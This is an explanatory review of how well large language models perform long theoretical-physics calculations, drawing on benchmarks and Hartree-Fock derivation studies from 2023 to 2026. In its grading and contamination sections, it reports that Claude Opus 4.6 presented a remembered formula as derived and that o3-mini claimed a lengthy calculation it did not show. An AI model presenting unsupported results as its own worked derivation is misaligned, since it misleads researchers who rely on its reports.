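# Can large language models carry out long calculations in theoretical physics? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

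## What is a long analytic calculation, and how can a model be tested on one?

Theoretical physicists describe nature with mathematical models and work out what follows from them. Much of their work is analytic calculation, in which they apply exact rules to symbols to derive a formula, or a number computed from one. A calculation can run to dozens of pages, and one wrong sign near the start can make everything after it wrong. Since 2023, physicists and computer scientists have been testing whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do such calculations.

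### What the theorist does

A pendulum is a short example that shows every part of a long calculation. A weight hangs from a string of length L, and the theorist wants to know how long one full swing takes. The theorist first picks a framework, here Newton's mechanics with no friction and a weightless string, and fixes conventions, such as measuring the angle θ from the vertical in radians. Newton's law then gives the equation of motion θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ″ is the angular acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This equation has no solution in elementary functions, so the theorist approximates. For small angles, sin θ is nearly θ, and replacing sin θ with θ gives a period of 2π√(L/g). Keeping the next term of sin θ takes perhaps a page of algebra and multiplies that period by (1 + θ₀²/16), where θ₀ is the widest angle of the swing.

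The theorist then checks the result. The units are right, since √(L/g) is a time, and as θ₀ shrinks, the correction disappears and the simple formula returns. But both checks would also pass if the 16 were an 8. To catch that error, the theorist has to solve the original equation numerically. For a swing of half a radian to either side, the true period is 1.6 percent longer than the simple formula predicts, while the wrong factor would make it 3.1 percent longer.

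Research calculations have the same parts, only many more of them. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes justified approximation as one of the things that set physics apart from formal mathematics. Its standard example is perturbation theory. The theorist splits the energy operator of a quantum system into a part that can be solved exactly and a small remainder, then computes corrections in powers of the remainder. The formula for the first correction is in any textbook, but it holds only if the remainder is small compared with the gaps between energy levels, and the theorist has to check that. Particle physicists compute similar corrections to a scattering amplitude, the quantity that determines the probability of a collision's outcome. They call the levels of correction loops, and each added loop makes the result more precise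 but is much harder to compute.

Models can go wrong even in plain algebra. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, describe one step of a longer problem, in which the model must find the leading real part of an expression for small k. The second-order real terms cancel exactly, so the answer appears only at fourth order. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini mostly followed the usual habit of stopping at second order.

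Conventions cause a different problem. Two textbooks may use definitions of the same coupling that differ by a factor of √2, so a familiar formula from one can be wrong in a derivation that follows the other.

### Models, agents and algebra systems

A large language model (from here on, a model) is a neural network trained on text that produces its answer one piece at a time, each depending on what came before. This process does not enforce the rules of algebra. A reasoning model is a model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. An agent is a model joined to software, called the harness, that lets it run code, read files, search and keep working over many steps.

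A computer algebra system, such as Maple or Mathematica, manipulates formulas by exact rules, so it does not lose minus signs. But someone has to enter the right expression, and as Chung and colleagues point out, the system often cannot handle the mathematical objects that theorists use. An agent can call such a system in the middle of a derivation, much as a physicist would.

### Why length matters

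If each step of a calculation is right with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody checks the work, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that one step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). A model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps if its per-step accuracy is 0.99, and about 693 if it is 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the model manage calculations ten times longer, even though it would barely show up in a test made of short problems.

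Checking can also have a large effect on the success rate. If a check after every step catches nine errors in ten, and the theorist repairs what it catches, the error rate per step drops from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. A hundred-step calculation then succeeds 90 percent of the time, up from 37 percent. The same check helps less if it is applied only to the finished result. Out of a hundred attempts, 37 are right and 63 are wrong. The check rejects 57 of the wrong results and accepts the other 6, so about one accepted result in seven is wrong.

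A second check that caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise 90 percent to 99, but only if it misses different errors from the first. If both checks rely on the same misread convention, the second adds nothing, and there is decent evidence that a model checking its own work has this problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the rate of recovering the right answer was on average 64.5 percent lower when the error was in the model's own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, so the models were able to correct such errors but often didn't without the prompt. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers of answers to medical image questions. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3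 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Neither experiment used physics, but the same problem probably affects derivations.

Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell. Reasoning models did not show this effect, so it probably matters less for the models of 2026. In a version where the whole sum came in one prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions with at least 80 percent success. By the simple formula, that is about one error in ten thousand steps, though adding two-digit numbers is much simpler than field theory.

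The formula pⁿ is a poor forecast of accuracy. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic recipes of different lengths. Average accuracy was 63 percent at 5 steps and 20 percent at 95. Extrapolating from the 5-step result with pⁿ would predict about 0.02 percent at 95 steps. The average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard recipes, and the strong models continue to succeed on the easy recipes as they get longer.

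Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate on software tasks. He withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, a constant rate predicts 0.1 percent success on tasks ten times as long and 93 percent on tasks a tenth as long. Hamilton's curve predicts about 6 percent and 84 percent. The formula explains why success falls as tasks get longer, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how long a derivation a given model can manage.

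### Choices in testing

Models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Building one involves several choices, each of which can hide something about a model's ability.

Final-answer grading scores only the end result. Chung and colleagues had models write the answer as a short piece of code, then ran it and the expert's version on the same inputs to compare the outputs. This is fast and needs no judgement, but they had to leave out any problem whose answer contained tensors, derivatives or integrals, because such answers have too many equivalent forms. Final-answer grading also gives full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel.

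A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory and had another model read the working behind each correct answer. On average, 7.2 percent of correct answers had a derivation that did not support them. The figure was 20 to 40 percent for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge, a number that characterises certain two-dimensional theories, as a function of a parameter λ. It gave the correct formula, but most likely from memory, because its last line of working implied a charge of 2 for every value of λ. The next line gave the formula, which does depend on λ, with a remark about sign tracking that "many references confirm".

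Rubric grading scores the derivation against a list of required points, so it can catch this, but competent markers are hard to find. Chung and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the marker, and nearly a fifth of its A grades went to solutions whose final answer failed the numerical test. Stronger models presumably mark better, but using them still means relying on one model to judge another.

Partial credit can flatter as well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, split each problem into parts, usually four or five. On derivations of published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 88 percent of the parts right but only 68 percent of the whole problems. A physicist who needs the finished derivation cares about the second number. (If the parts had failed independently, only about 58 percent of the problems would have come out whole. Mistakes bunch together in physics too.)

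The source of the problems also matters, because a model may have been trained on a test problem or its answer. This is called contamination, and it is hard to rule out with published problems. One TPBench problem resembles a textbook derivation of the geometry around a rotating black hole. On one attempt, o3-mini wrote "after a (lengthy) calculation" and gave the right formula without showing any calculation. Benchmark builders respond by altering published problems, keeping some problems private, or collecting unpublished ones, as Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did for *TheoPhysEval*. However, outsiders cannot inspect a hidden answer key, and Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that answer keys and graders can be wrong.

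Testers must also decide which tools to allow. *PRL-Bench* (2026) lets models run code but not search, since a search might turn up the paper behind the problem. A test without tools measures a skill that few physicists would rely on, and it can make slips in algebra look like the main weakness. On a second set of problems, Zhang and colleagues compared 209 pairs of answers with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The two conditions also differed in how much reasoning the models could do, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement.

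A tester can also accept the model's answer to a single prompt, or have a physicist check the working and ask the model to revisit doubtful lines. Involving a physicist is closer to how people use models, but it makes it less clear how much of the calculation the model did. Telling a model that the third line has a sign error may solve the hardest part for it. A single prompt avoids this problem, but it penalises a model for ambiguities that one question would settle. Lu and colleagues observe that models given an unclear statement tend to pick an interpretation at random and continue.

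Finally, a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. A model with a 90 percent chance of solving each of fifty problems will usually score between 82 and 98 percent in a single run, so a gap of a few points between two models on such a test means little. Running the test several times helps, but the reader needs to know how the testers combined the results. On TPBench's research-level problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7 percent over five attempts, and 18 percent if only the best attempt counted. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five attempts is right.

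### Set calculations and open questions

Nearly all of these tests need an answer key, which limits them to set calculations, where someone else has chosen the question, a known method applies and an answer exists. The wording also indicates that the stated assumptions are enough, and often that the result is a single closed formula, which makes it clear when to stop. With an open research question, nobody knows any of this in advance. A theorist may spend a month on an integral and then discover that it has no closed form, or that the problem required a different integral.

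"Research-level" usually refers to the first kind. Chung and colleagues describe their hardest problems as steps inside a paper, most of which a good graduate student could do. A full paper has to establish why a question matters and put together a series of such steps to answer it. Some tests fall between the two kinds. The second set in *PHYRD* changes a condition in a published result, so the solver has to work out which of the old arguments still hold and replace the others. That is closer to research than reproducing a known derivation, although the problem setters had already checked that the altered theory makes sense and that the derivation works.

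## What could models calculate in 2023 and 2024?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was the strongest public model for most of that year. It was not a reasoning model, but it would write out its working if asked. In July 2023 two groups published tests that included university physics, and GPT-4 got most of the physics problems wrong in both.

### Exam and textbook problems

Sawada, Paleka and colleagues (2023) tested models in *ARB* on physics problems from a book series of PhD qualifying questions from American universities. GPT-4 found the right formula for 28 percent of the problems that asked for one, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude v1.3, for 11 percent. There were only 18 such problems, so GPT-4 got about five right. When the graders read GPT-4's working, they found correct reasoning in only 12 percent. Sawada and colleagues suspect that some of the other right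 answers came from memory. On problems with a numerical answer, GPT-4 scored 6 percent and took a wrong approach to 80 percent of them.

The graders also marked the formula problems out of ten against a list of required steps, and GPT-4 averaged 5.0. It often got a good part of a solution right, but seldom all of it. Sawada and colleagues found it good at recalling the relevant physics and weaker at the mathematical manipulation that followed.

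In *SciBench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) used easier problems, taken from college textbooks. Each answer was a single number, and anything within 5 percent counted as right. They tested GPT-4 with the problem alone, and also with a few worked examples and the option of writing Python code for the arithmetic.

| Physics textbook | Bare problem | Worked examples and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of Physics | 23% | 29% |
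| Classical Dynamics of Particles and Systems | 26% | 23% |
| Statistical Thermodynamics | 18% | 34% |

The help made a real difference only in thermodynamics. A problem from a chemistry textbook suggests why. GPT-4 had to calculate how much more energy a hot body emits at one wavelength than at another. Working by hand, it wrote down the correct formula but got the arithmetic wrong. When it wrote a program instead, the arithmetic was no longer a problem, but it put one of the wavelengths in the wrong place in the formula.

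Nobody divided these problems into steps for GPT-4. The successes were its own, apart from any it remembered, and there weren't many of them.

### A research calculation in small pieces

In *Quantum Many-Body Physics Calculations with Large Language Models*, Pan, Mudur and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 could reproduce derivations from 15 research papers when a physicist divided them into steps. They posted the work in March 2024 and published it in *Communications Physics* in 2025. To their knowledge, nobody had tested a model on research-level physics before.

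All 15 papers use the Hartree-Fock method, a standard way to handle large numbers of electrons that repel one another. The exact problem is too hard to solve for more than a few electrons, because the motion of each depends on all the others. Hartree-Fock replaces the effect of the others with an average field. The theorist starts from the Hamiltonian, the operator for the total energy, and derives a simpler one that uses this field. The field and the arrangement of the electrons depend on each other, so the theorist guesses the averages, solves the simpler problem, computes new averages from the solution and repeats until they stop changing. The conditions that the final averages must satisfy are called the self-consistency equations.

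Pan and colleagues tested the derivation of the simpler Hamiltonian and left the numerical solution aside. They chose the papers from 807 preprints that had appeared in the journals of the American Physical Society over a decade, and divided the derivation into five steps:

1. Write down the Hamiltonian, with the kinds of particle, how they move and how they interact.
2. Rewrite it in terms of momentum instead of position, by a Fourier transform.
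3. Replace each product of four operators with averages times pairs of operators.
4. Simplify the result and sort it into direct and exchange terms.
5. Use the symmetries of the system to find which averages can differ from zero.

They then split each step into smaller tasks and wrote a prompt template for each one, with blanks for whatever varies from paper to paper, such as the symbols, the kinds of particle and the form of the interaction. Each paper had more than 76 blanks to fill. In the main test, the researchers filled in the blanks correctly before giving GPT-4 the templates. The templates also contained worked examples, and the template for step 3 included an instruction to be "extremely cautious about the order of the index and sign".

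A human expert checked each response and corrected any errors before it went into the next prompt, so GPT-4 never had to build on its own mistakes.

### The central step

Most of the physics enters in step 3, which is also where it is easiest to lose a sign. The operator c†α adds an electron in state α, and cα removes one. The label α covers everything that distinguishes the state, including whether the electron's spin is up or down. A repulsion between two electrons involves four operators, c†α c†β cγ cδ, which remove two electrons and add two.

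To simplify this, the theorist groups the operators into two pairs and treats each pair as its average plus a small deviation. If A and B are the pairs, and angle brackets mean an average, then dropping the product of the two deviations gives

AB ≈ ⟨A⟩B + ⟨B⟩A − ⟨A⟩⟨B⟩

Each c† can pair with either c, so there are two groupings, and Hartree-Fock keeps both:

c†α c†β cγ cδ ≈ ⟨c†α cδ⟩ c†β cγ + ⟨c†β cγ⟩ c†α cδ − ⟨c†α cγ⟩ c†β cδ − ⟨c†β cδ⟩ c†α cγ + constant

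The terms with plus signs are the direct terms, and those with minus signs are the exchange terms. The signs come from Wick's theorem, the general rule behind this expansion, which gives a factor of −1 each time two neighbouring electron operators change places. Moving cδ next to c†α takes two swaps, past cγ and c†β, so the sign is plus. Moving cγ next to c†α takes only one, past c†β, so the sign is minus. The constant, −⟨c†α cδ⟩⟨c†β cγ⟩ + ⟨c†α cγ⟩⟨c†β cδ⟩, corrects the total energy for double counting and has no effect on how the electrons move.

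The simplest place to apply this is the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a lattice. Two electrons on the same site must have opposite spins, and they cost an energy U. The interaction on one site is U n↑ n↓, where n↑ = c†↑ c↑ counts the electrons with spin up and n↓ those with spin down. Written in the order used above, it is U c†↑ c†↓ c↓ c↑. Putting ↑ for α and δ, and ↓ for β and γ, gives

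U n↑ n↓ ≈ U [⟨n↑⟩ n↓ + ⟨n↓⟩ n↑ − ⟨c†↑ c↓⟩ c†↓ c↑ − ⟨c†↓ c↑⟩ c†↑ c↓] + constant

*Multiplicity, localization, and domains in the Hartree-Fock ground state* (Matsuyama and Greensite, 2022) uses the same four terms with the same signs. In the direct terms, each electron interacts with the average number of electrons of opposite spin. The exchange terms flip a spin, and their averages are nonzero only where the spins point at least partly sideways.

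GPT-4 handled the general version of this step well. Pan and colleagues print GPT-4's expansion for one of the papers, which studies a material with several orbitals and a repulsion that acts at a distance. All six terms have the right sign, including the two in the constant.

### What one wrong sign does

A single sign error would give both exchange terms of the Hubbard model incorrect plus signs, because physicists usually write only one of the two and add "+ h.c." for its Hermitian conjugate.

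The effect is easier to follow in terms of the magnetisation, the average spin on a site, with components mx, my and mz. In the form that Langmann and Lenells (2025), in *Update of Hartree-Fock theory for Hubbard-like models*, use, the part of the correct Hamiltonian that involves spin is

−(U/2)(mx sx + my sy + mz sz)

on each site, where sx, sy and sz are the spin operators. The z term comes from the direct terms and the other two from exchange. With the wrong exchange sign it becomes

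−(U/2)(−mx sx − my sy + mz sz)

Now the theorist has to solve for the magnetisation. The simplest case has no hopping, one electron per site on average and a magnetisation m along x. With the temperature T in units of energy, the correct Hamiltonian gives the self-consistency equation m = tanh(Um/4T). If U is 8T, this becomes m = tanh(2m), which has a solution at m ≈ 0.96, so the site is almost fully magnetised. (A single site would not really magnetise on its own. Hartree-Fock exaggerates magnetism even when the algebra is correct.) With the wrong sign, the equation becomes m = −tanh(2m), and its only solution is m = 0.

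The second equation looks plausible because it has the right units and number of terms, and it behaves properly when U goes to zero. A solver that averages the old and new values of m on each pass, as is common practice, settles on zero after a few passes, so the theorist would conclude that the electrons do not magnetise in that direction. Comparing the magnetisation along different axes exposes the error. The Hubbard model has no preferred direction for spin, so the values along x and z should be equal, but with the wrong sign the magnetisation comes out at 0.96 along z and zero along x.

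The mistake does no harm if the theorist only allows spins that point up or down, because both exchange averages are then zero and their sign doesn't matter. *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Electronic Correlations in Models and Materials* (2010) even treats the Hubbard interaction as having no exchange term. So a derivation with the wrong sign can reproduce a paper's results exactly, then fail when someone reuses it for a system with tilted spins.

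A converged solution is weak evidence that the equations are right. Matsuyama and Greensite solved the correct equations from different random starting points and found a great many solutions. The energies of these solutions typically differed by about one part in ten thousand, but their patterns of magnetisation varied widely, so a strange result from a wrong equation would not stand out much.

Physicists have overlooked errors in Hartree-Fock theory too. Langmann and Lenells found that well-known phase diagrams of the Hubbard model, which show when the model is magnetic, are qualitatively wrong. The mistake goes back to a 1966 paper in which David Penn compared the energies of competing solutions at a fixed number of electrons. He should have fixed the chemical potential, the energy it takes to add one more electron. Later authors repeated the mistake for decades. Theorists make it when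 they choose between solutions, after they have derived the Hamiltonian, so a test that ends at the Hamiltonian, like that of Pan and colleagues, would not catch it.

### How GPT-4 scored

With corrections along the way, GPT-4 got the final Hamiltonian right for 13 of the 15 papers and made minor errors in the other two. Haining Pan, the first author and an expert in the method, scored every response on four criteria: whether it followed the instructions, whether the mathematics was accurate, whether the reasoning agreed with the laws of physics, and whether the result was correct. He gave 0, 50 or 100 points for each criterion, and the average over all criteria and papers was 87.5.

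Of the four points that Pan and colleagues single out, mathematical accuracy scored highest, at above 95, and correctness of the result scored lowest. Correctness would be expected to score lowest, since any kind of error tends to spoil the result. The averages for all five steps were high, and Pan and colleagues highlight how well GPT-4 built the Hamiltonian in step 1 and handled the operator algebra in step 3.

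The reported errors are small. GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indices or subscripts, and sometimes used its own conventions instead of those specified in the prompt. It also got the sign wrong in the momentum shift caused by a magnetic field. Pan deducted half the physics points for this last kind of error. A response with such an error could also lose half the correctness points and still average 75, so partial credit probably inflates the 87.5.

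Memorization probably does not explain the scores. GPT-4 did as well on papers that appeared after September 2021, when most of its training data ended, as on earlier ones. It also did as well on intermediate results that the papers leave out as on results that they print. GPT-4 may still have remembered similar derivations, since Hartree-Fock calculations are common in textbooks and in thousands of other papers, but it was not copying these 15 papers. While marking its work, the researchers also found typos in some of the published papers.

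### How much of the work the physicists did

In the main test, the researchers chose the method, set the order of the steps, supplied the notation and worked examples, and corrected any errors. GPT-4 did the algebra for each prompt. The algebra is a substantial part of the work and takes graduate training to do reliably, but GPT-4 needed too much supervision to be doing the calculation independently.

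Because an expert corrected every intermediate result, GPT-4's success rate of 13 in 15, or 87 percent, is closer to a measure of how well it did one step from a correct starting point than of how often it could have completed a whole derivation. One of the derivations took eleven prompts. By the formula pⁿ, a model that gets each prompt right 90 percent of the time would get all eleven right only about 31 percent of the time, but with an expert correcting every intermediate result, its last answer would be right 90 percent of the time.

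GPT-4 could not have taken over the checking. When Pan and colleagues asked it to mark its own responses as correct or incorrect, its accuracy was 69 to 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At its better setting, it caught 72.5 percent of the responses that were not fully correct, so more than a quarter of these would have gone through to the next step.

GPT-4 was also worse at filling in the blanks than at the algebra. In a separate test, the researchers gave it excerpts chosen from each paper and asked it to complete the templates. It did well with facts about the material and symbols that the excerpt defined. It did worst with conventions that physicists rarely write down, such as how to express the Fourier transform of an operator. On 40 blanks from the templates for the Fourier transform of the interaction, it scored 44 out of 100. Adding one worked example to the prompt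 raised the score to 80, which suggests that much of the trouble was in knowing what kind of answer each blank needed.

The most ambitious trial started from only a paper's abstract. GPT-4 answered ten questions about the physical system, and those answers went into the templates. After six pages of calculation, it reached the correct Hamiltonian. However, the trial covered only one paper, which Pan had co-authored. The researchers still supplied the notation, and GPT-4 needed two or three attempts at some of the questions, so someone had to know which attempt was right. In the abstract of a later talk, *Automating Hartree-Fock mean-field theory for condensed matter physics*, the group concludes that models can assist with specific calculations "with structured guidance", which seems fair.

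Several of the same researchers then helped build a test in which no expert corrected the model after each step. Cui, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) used the same 15 papers in *CURIE* and put all the instructions for a derivation, 13 to 19 steps by their count, into a single prompt of about 6,000 words. The model had to fill in the blanks as well as derive the Hamiltonian at each step. Most of the models were from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5.

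The scores were very low. The main measure was how much a response's wording overlapped with the expert's solution, and the best model scored about 23 out of 100. A correct formula loses points on this measure if it is written in an unfamiliar form, so the measure is a poor test of the physics. Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade most of the models on a scale where 0 means major errors, 0.5 many minor ones and 1 few or none. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, with 0.21. GPT-4o itself got 0.06, partly because it did not follow the formatting instructions.

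The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because the grading changed as well as the amount of help. Still, a drop this large suggests that the physicists' help was essential to the earlier success, at least for the models of 2024. Testers soon stopped writing such templates. Chung and colleagues set whole problems without them in TPBench in 2025, and by late 2026 physicists could give a model a new research calculation in a single prompt.

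## How have benchmark scores moved from one model generation to the next?

Scores show whether a newer model is better than an older one only if both were given the same problems. Otherwise, the newer model may have scored higher because its test was easier. Three physics benchmarks from 2025 have scores for more than one generation of models. TPBench covers the change from ordinary chat models to the first reasoning models, CMT-Benchmark covers models up to the summer of 2025, and CritPt has scores up to late 2026.

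### The first reasoning models on TPBench

Chung and colleagues sorted the 57 problems of TPBench into five levels: two undergraduate levels with 21 problems, two graduate levels with 25, and one research level with 11. When the project began, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the strongest model available. By the time the paper appeared in February 2025, OpenAI had released the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released another, R1. The scores are averages over five attempts at each problem.

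| Level | Problems | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy undergraduate | 8 | 75% | 85% | 97% | 72% | 95% |
| Undergraduate | 13 | 86% | 97% | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| Easy graduate | 11 | 25% | 76% | 87% | 29% | 76% |
| Graduate | 14 | 9% | 34% | 57% | 11% | 49% |
| Research | 11 | 0% | 18% | 15% | 0% | 7% |

The biggest gains came on the graduate problems. On the harder graduate level, GPT-4o got about 6 of 70 attempts right, and o3-mini, released eight months later, got about 40. The undergraduate problems had nearly stopped being a useful test.

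Scores on the research problems changed much less. o1 got about 10 of its 55 attempts right, and o3-mini got about 8 of 55. Chung and colleagues suggest that o1 did better because it knew more of the literature, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Each model failed every attempt at eight of the eleven problems.

Reasoning training was probably enough to produce most of the jump in scores, without a base model that was larger or had more knowledge. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 to reason at length, so the two models share most of their underlying knowledge. V3 scored about the same as GPT-4o at every level, and R1 scored about the same as o1 or better on the graduate problems.

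Chung and colleagues encouraged these models to check their algebra in Python, but this barely improved the results. Mainly to see whether solutions could be found online, they also gave some of the research problems to OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, and it solved none of them.

### Judgement questions in CMT-Benchmark

Haining Pan, who had marked GPT-4's Hartree-Fock derivations in 2024, later worked with an international panel of condensed-matter theorists on a test with no templates or corrections. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 50 original problems that the panel would expect a strong graduate student to solve. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools. A program compared the final answer with the problem author's and gave no partial credit. Some answers contain quantum operators, whose order matters, so the program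 rewrote both formulas in a standard order before comparing them.

GPT-5 did best of the 17 models, solving 15 of the 50 problems, or 30 percent. The average was 11.4 percent, and 18 of the problems were not solved by any model.

Among OpenAI's models, scores rose from 2 percent for GPT-4o and 4 percent for GPT-4.1 to 26 percent for o3 and 30 percent for GPT-5. Part of that rise comes from how the panel wrote the problems. Panel members could test drafts on GPT-4o and three of Google's Gemini models, and they used these tests to make the problems harder, which lowers the scores of those four models in particular. GPT-4.1 was not one of the four, so it is a fairer starting point, though it probably shares many of GPT-4o's weaknesses.

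Newer models from other companies did not always score higher. Anthropic's five Claude models scored between 2 and 10 percent. Claude Opus 4 solved one more problem than its successor, Opus 4.1, but with a single attempt per problem, that difference is too small to show which is better.

Pan and colleagues also report the scores by type of problem. Converted from percentages to numbers of problems, the results for the two best models were:

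| Type of problem | Number | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diagonalization (solving a small system completely) | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Hartree-Fock | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Density matrix renormalization group (compressing the quantum state, usually of a chain) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Quantum Monte Carlo (random sampling) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Variational Monte Carlo (improving a trial state by random sampling) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
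| Projected entangled pair states (building a state from a network of small arrays) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Statistical mechanics | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Model building and general principles | 16 | 6 | 3 |

All 17 models failed both problems on variational Monte Carlo, and only o3 and Claude Opus 4 solved any of the problems on the density matrix renormalization group. There are few problems on these methods, so the table is weak evidence about which methods are hard for models. Fifteen of the 17 models solved exactly one of the five Hartree-Fock problems, probably the same one each time.

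The problems themselves are more informative. One of the two variational Monte Carlo problems concerns a wavefunction ψ(x), which gives a number for each arrangement x of spins on a square lattice. The physical state should stay the same when the lattice is rotated by 90 degrees, but this wavefunction changes. The solver has to identify which of five formulas restore the symmetry.

Adding or multiplying the values of ψ at the four rotated copies of x works. Adding them with alternating signs, (−1)ⁿ, also works, because a quarter turn then only flips the overall sign of the wavefunction, which has no measurable effect. The next formula replaces (−1)ⁿ with e^{iπn²}, but the two factors are equal for every whole number n, so the formula is the same. The last one rotates all four copies by the same quarter turn, which doesn't help. A physicist can work through all of this in a few lines, with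 little algebra to get wrong.

Some wrong answers violated basic physical principles. In the Ising model, each spin on a lattice points up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to align. Textbooks often add a sideways field that counteracts this tendency. If the field is weak, the spins point mostly up or mostly down, although the two directions are equivalent, and physicists say that the symmetry between them is broken. Above a certain strength, the field restores the symmetry. The panel's problem included a second field along the up-down axis, so up and down were never equivalent and there was no symmetry to break. Some models still predicted a symmetry-breaking transition. Pan and colleagues found that models often recall the textbook case associated with a familiar term and then make mistakes when the problem differs slightly from it.

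Models made a similar mistake about quantum Monte Carlo, which sometimes becomes very slow because positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, a difficulty called the sign problem. Models often incorrectly gave the sign problem as the answer to a question about what limits a certain simulation. Some of them answered correctly when the prompt stated that there was no sign problem.

These errors occur when the solver interprets the problem, before any algebra, so reliable algebra would not prevent them. They would also be harder to catch than the wrong exchange sign in a Hartree-Fock derivation, since every later line could follow correctly from the mistaken start.

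### A CritPt problem and its grading

CritPt has the longest record of scores. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists wrote from their own research. Each took over 40 hours of expert work on average. The physicists compare them to warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. Some involve computation or experimental design, so CritPt does not test only analytic calculation.

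The physicists chose answers for CritPt that a model could not find online or guess. Many results in physics are easy to guess because they come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system. The answers in CritPt are therefore usually long decimals, large integers or complicated formulas that depend on the system. Where the physicists could not avoid a yes-or-no question, they grouped several together and required the model to get all of them right.

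Zhu and colleagues published one challenge in full and kept the answers to the other 70 private. The published challenge is about a quantum computer that stores two qubits of information in four physical qubits so that it can detect many errors. Each two-qubit gate fails with probability p, and a failure causes one of 15 equally likely errors. The solver has to find the fidelity of the stored state, which is the probability that the state is correct given that no check has detected an error.

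A smaller version of the problem has only two gates and can be solved by hand. Each gate entangles one pair of qubits. Three of the 15 errors leave the pair unchanged, and the other 12 fall into three kinds of damage, with four errors in each. A pair therefore stays intact with probability 1 − 4p/5 and suffers each kind of damage with probability 4p/15. The checks miss the damage only if both pairs suffer the same kind. The probability of this is 3(4p/15)², or 16p²/75. The probability that the checks detect nothing is

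(1 − 4p/5)² + 16p²/75 = 1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75

and so the fidelity is

F = 1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75)

The full challenge has five gates and a fifth qubit that serves as an extra check. Each gate can work or fail in 15 ways, so there are 16⁵, or about a million, combinations to account for. The answer is F = 1 − N/D, with

N = (16/25)p² − (128/125)p³ + (2048/3375)p⁴ − (32768/253125)p⁵

D = 1 − (68/15)p + (704/75)p² − (32768/3375)p³ + (253952/50625)p⁴ − (262144/253125)p⁵

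The correct answer would be hard to guess. A physicist might well keep only the leading term and write 1 − 16p²/25, which is off by about two parts in a million for p = 0.01, but this approximation scores zero in CritPt.

For grading, the model answers two prompts. It first solves the problem in its own way, then copies its final formula into a short code template. A program checks whether this formula is algebraically equal to the expert's. For numerical answers, the experts set a tolerance, and every part of a multi-part answer must be correct. A solution with errors that cancel could still earn credit, but that must be rare for answers like this one.

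GPT-5 solved the two-gate version in all five attempts and the full challenge in none. When it could run code, it solved the full challenge four times out of five, presumably because a program can go through the combinations without missing any. When it could also search the web, it succeeded only twice. The physicist who reviewed its work noted that it sometimes ran code where a derivation by hand would have been simpler, and searched the web excessively before judging what was relevant.

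### Parts of a problem and whole problems

Zhu and colleagues split each challenge into two to four checkpoints, 190 in all. A checkpoint may be an intermediate step, a special case or a simplified version, like the two-gate problem above. The models worked through the checkpoints in order, in a single conversation.

| Model | Full challenges | Checkpoints | Checkpoints, with correct earlier answers supplied |
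|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 1.4% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

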